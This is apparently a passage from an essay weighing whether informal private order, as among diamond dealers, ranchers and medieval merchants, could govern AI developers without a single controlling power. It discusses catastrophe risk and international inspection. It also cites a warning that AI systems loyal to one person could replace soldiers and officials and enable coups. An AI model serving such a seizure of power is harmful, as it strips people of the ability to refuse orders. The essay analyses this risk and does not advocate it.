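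Even if Sagy is right that states often helped create such groups, a group might have been able to manage without the state once it existed.

The cases that allow a test of whether informal order depends on the state give different results. Shasta's ranchers treated stray cattle the same way under both fencing rules, and diamond dealers lost trust in each other even though the courts stayed open. But Monhegan's fishers needed the legislature when a larger harbour challenged them, and managers in eastern Europe who trusted their courts were more willing to deal with strangers.

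Some of these groups may have needed the state, but only a little. New York judges confirmed the Diamond Dealers Club's awards without deciding who had been right in the underlying disputes. Whalers could be years away from a courtroom. No official ran either group's business or supervised its everyday dealings. So even if these groups always depended on the state, their cases count against the conclusion that AI needs a single controller.

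A group needs more help from the state when its members have more to gain by cheating. In the earlier game, the trader could gain 60 by cheating but would lose 40 in future business, so an expected penalty of 20 was enough to deter him. If he could gain 600 and the future business were still worth 40, the state would have to add 560, and the informal sanction would hardly matter. Distant courts could support merchants partly because few single deals were worth more than a merchant's career. A developer that expects to win the race to superhuman AI may be closer to the trader who could gain 600.

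### Who makes the soldiers obey?

Hobbes's critics can also argue that every sovereign depends on informal order, because officials and soldiers have to choose to obey. Hume observed in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors. A sultan of Egypt might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Fear of the ruler can't fully explain obedience, because one man can't hurt many people alone. People fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders. According to Hume, those others obey because they think the government is useful or that the ruler has a right to power.

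The economist Kaushik Basu has built a theory of law on this idea. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, Basu complains that economists usually assume police officers and judges will simply do their jobs, although these officials have aims of their own. In his theory, a new law has no effect until people expect each other to act on it. A police officer may arrest a thief because she expects trouble from her superiors if she doesn't, and they may expect trouble from theirs. Basu compares this with caste in India. People who don't believe in caste may still shun anyone who breaks its rules, because they fear their neighbours will shun them if they don't.

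*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes a legal order with no enforcer at the top. In its model, two buyers deal with a seller who can cheat either of them, and a buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. Suppose the seller gains 15 by cheating and loses 10 for each buyer who boycotts. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller, so each needs the other's help.

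But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. They need a public authority to say which actions deserve a boycott, as the lawspeaker helped to do in Iceland. Each buyer must expect the other to follow these rulings, and must like them well enough to join a boycott when only the other has been cheated. Hadfield and Weingast argue that the rulings therefore have to be clear, stable and impartial, and that both buyers must be able to present their side.

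The same model can describe citizens who want to restrain a ruler. Hadfield and Weingast think the rule of law depends on ordinary people's support, so it is unlikely to work if a state agency does all the enforcing. They add that the law needs to protect only those whose help is essential to enforcement. This fits the cases uncomfortably well, since Icelandic farmhands and Somalia's Bantu farmers could do little to help enforce a judgment and got little protection.

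Hobbes accepted part of this argument. In the second part of *Leviathan*, he writes that any state will soon dissolve if its people stop obeying. But a Hobbesian can reply that obedience is easier to sustain than promises between rivals. A soldier who mutinies while all the others obey will probably face a firing squad, so he does best to obey too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by cheating even if everyone else is honest. People might therefore manage to agree on a ruler even though they couldn't keep the peace without one.

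This reply is persuasive. Hume and Basu show that force can't explain obedience at every level, since nobody stands above the sovereign to compel its enforcers. It doesn't follow that everyone else could do without them. But a ruler's need for obedience is also a safeguard, because soldiers who will defend a city may refuse to fire on it.

### If private order is enough, why are states everywhere?

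Nearly everyone now lives under a government, which is odd if private order is enough. *Trade, Power, and Political Economy*, a response to Stringham's work, suggests that politics follows wealth, because people who trade successfully become worth taxing or robbing. Philip IV's treatment of the merchants at Champagne fits this account well.

Private order might also turn into government without a king's help. Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, imagine a society in which people hire private agencies to protect them. The agencies agree to take disputes between their customers to arbitrators instead of fighting. They therefore have to decide which agencies can join, who will arbitrate and how to punish a member that ignores a ruling. Once they can do that, they can also refuse to arbitrate with a new agency. The newcomer must then either fight over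 every dispute or keep backing down, and customers have little use for an agency that does either. Members that make a separate deal with it risk expulsion. Without new rivals, the old agencies could eventually start to tax people.

Bryan Caplan and Stringham object, in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, that this confuses two kinds of cooperation. Agencies that settle disputes peacefully have no reason to stop, because fighting is expensive, but the members of a cartel can each gain by secretly breaking its rules. Cowen and Sutter accept that a cartel is harder to sustain, but reply that running an arbitration system also takes a lot of organisation, and that the same organisation can help sustain a cartel. Their example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which was founded in the early 1900s to make American college football less violent and later limited what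 colleges could give their players to tuition, room and board. The diamond dealers' attempt to expel Rapaport also supports Cowen and Sutter.

In Cato Unbound's *Anarchy From a Policy Perspective* (2007), the economist Randall Holcombe fears that protection firms would become mafias, fight over territory and merge into governments worse than the present ones. Leeson and Stringham had already answered an earlier version of the claim that government is inevitable. They point out that someone in 1500 could have concluded by the same reasoning that democracy was impossible, since monarchy was everywhere. They also argue that the strong will conquer the weak only if they lose very little by fighting.

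The weak can sometimes raise that cost. In nineteenth-century West Central Africa, travelling middlemen were strong enough to rob the people who produced goods for export. So the producers kept nothing in stock and offered to supply goods to middlemen who paid in advance. Once a middleman had paid, he had good reason to protect the producers until they delivered.

Holcombe replied to Leeson and Stringham that governments had displaced every stateless society on their list except Somalia. This shows that states are good at displacing other arrangements, which may have more to do with armies than with the safety of ordinary people. But people who want security need an order that will last. If power over AI also tends to concentrate, a controller might emerge even if nobody planned for one.

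### Debts, cattle and catastrophes

A diamond dealer can repay a debt, and Somali custom sets compensation even for killing a man, at 100 camels. If someone used AI to design a disease that killed a tenth of humanity, no payment could make up for the deaths, and the people liable might not be alive to pay.

Informal order can also fail occasionally without ruining a market. Suppose AI developers face 20 serious temptations a year to take a dangerous shortcut, and their reputations stop them 99 times out of 100. The chance of at least one lapse in ten years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Most trading clubs would be happy with that record, but it would be disastrous if each lapse could cause a catastrophe. Even if the developers resisted 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a lapse would be about 18 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to a government that enforces its rules imperfectly,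 so it supports better prevention, and supports state control only if the state can prevent more lapses.

Lutter makes the related point that markets are good at satisfying unusual desires, which is why shoppers can choose between more than 23 types of deodorant. But a market in violence would also serve the few people who want to terrorise their neighbours, as the Ku Klux Klan did. The people Bostrom worries about, who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, are an extreme example. The history of merchants and ranchers gives no reason to think that gossip would stop them.

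Private order can also prevent harm. By 2001, Stringham writes, fraudsters were stealing more than $10 million a month from PayPal, whose annual revenue was only $14 million. The FBI was little help, and asked PayPal what a banner ad was. PayPal instead developed software that worked with human staff to spot and suspend suspicious accounts.

AI developers can do something similar by watching how customers use their models. But PayPal could suspend any account on its own system, and it had a strong reason to do so because it bore the losses from fraud. A developer can't switch off a rival's model, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the public.

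Many of the harms from AI are less dramatic. Faulty code, leaked data and bad advice can cost a customer money, and the customer can complain, sue or buy from someone else. The experience of Vietnamese manufacturers and New York dealers applies directly to these cases, and it suggests that reputation can do much to limit such harms.

### Some enforcement, or one controller?

It is misleading to cite the diamond dealers as evidence that AI companies need no law, because the dealers had law. It is equally misleading to say that AI has no sovereign over it and must be given one, because it already has one, at least inside the United States.

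The support that American developers get from the state may still be too weak to counter the temptation to take shortcuts. A court that awards damages after an accident is useful when the company can pay and the victims are alive. A fine of $1 million does almost nothing to deter a shortcut worth $5 billion. These limits are a good reason for stronger penalties, and for inspections that catch a dangerous project before it causes harm.

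"A single controlling power" over AI might mean a regulator whose rules bind everyone, or one project that builds and runs all the most capable systems. Evidence that merchants needed courts supports the regulator, if it supports either, and isn't a reason to put all advanced AI in one project. A government can make every developer accept inspections while several companies go on building models, just as Hobbes's sovereign could protect farmers without running all the farms.

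A single project could also remove the safeguard that Hume noticed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and warns that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Nobody would then be left to refuse an order. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the law has to protect the people whose help is essential to enforcing it, but with such systems in place, most people's help would no longer be essential.

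Forethought therefore advises governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to avoid a centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks. A Hobbesian will say that they do need one, but then has to show that several developers are more dangerous than one ruler whom nobody can disobey, and the cases of private order can't settle that comparison.

### No common power between states

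The best Hobbesian rejoinder starts from the fact that no government can compel every developer in the world. If Washington slows American companies, Beijing may gain the lead, and vice versa, so each government has a reason to relax its own rules. Hobbes thought kings could live with such rivalry because each still protected his own subjects. But if a careless project in one country could kill people everywhere, even a well-governed country could not protect its citizens. This argument depends only on the weak premise, and nothing in the history of Iceland or the diamond trade refutes it.

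Leeson and Stringham reply to arguments for world government by pointing out that states have always existed in anarchy with each other. Strong countries don't conquer all the rest, partly because even small countries can inflict heavy losses on an invader. This is a fair answer to the claim that anarchy must end in one ruler. It is less reassuring about AI, because the threat of retaliation can deter only deliberate attacks, not accidents.

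Legal scholars disagree about whether rules between states can work without a common power. Hadfield and Weingast describe one side as relying on retaliation, reputation and exclusion, while sceptics think that governments comply only when it suits their interests at home. In their own model, a seller cheats if either of two buyers refuses to join a boycott. An agreement on AI might depend on similar cooperation. The United States and China might each need the other's help to stop a third country from training a dangerous AI model, so both would have to think the rules worth enforcing. The boycott model gives less reason to hope that the two would restrain each other, because few other countries are strong enough to punish either of them.

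However, the Hobbesian also has to explain where the common power would come from. Two governments that can't trust each other to limit their training runs would need far more trust to hand their most powerful systems to a shared authority. Each would gain most from cheating during the handover, since a government that secretly kept its strongest models might be able to dominate the authority and everyone who had obeyed it. A Hobbesian can answer that they would need this trust only once, because the authority could enforce everything afterwards, but that doesn't remove the risk during the handover itself.

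The common power could also come from conquest, if one AI project got so far ahead that every government had to submit to it. People in other countries would have no say in who ran it. Mutual inspection would require less trust than a handover and wouldn't need a conqueror. Each government would let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres, and could resume training if it caught the other cheating. This could work only while dangerous models need data centres too large to hide.
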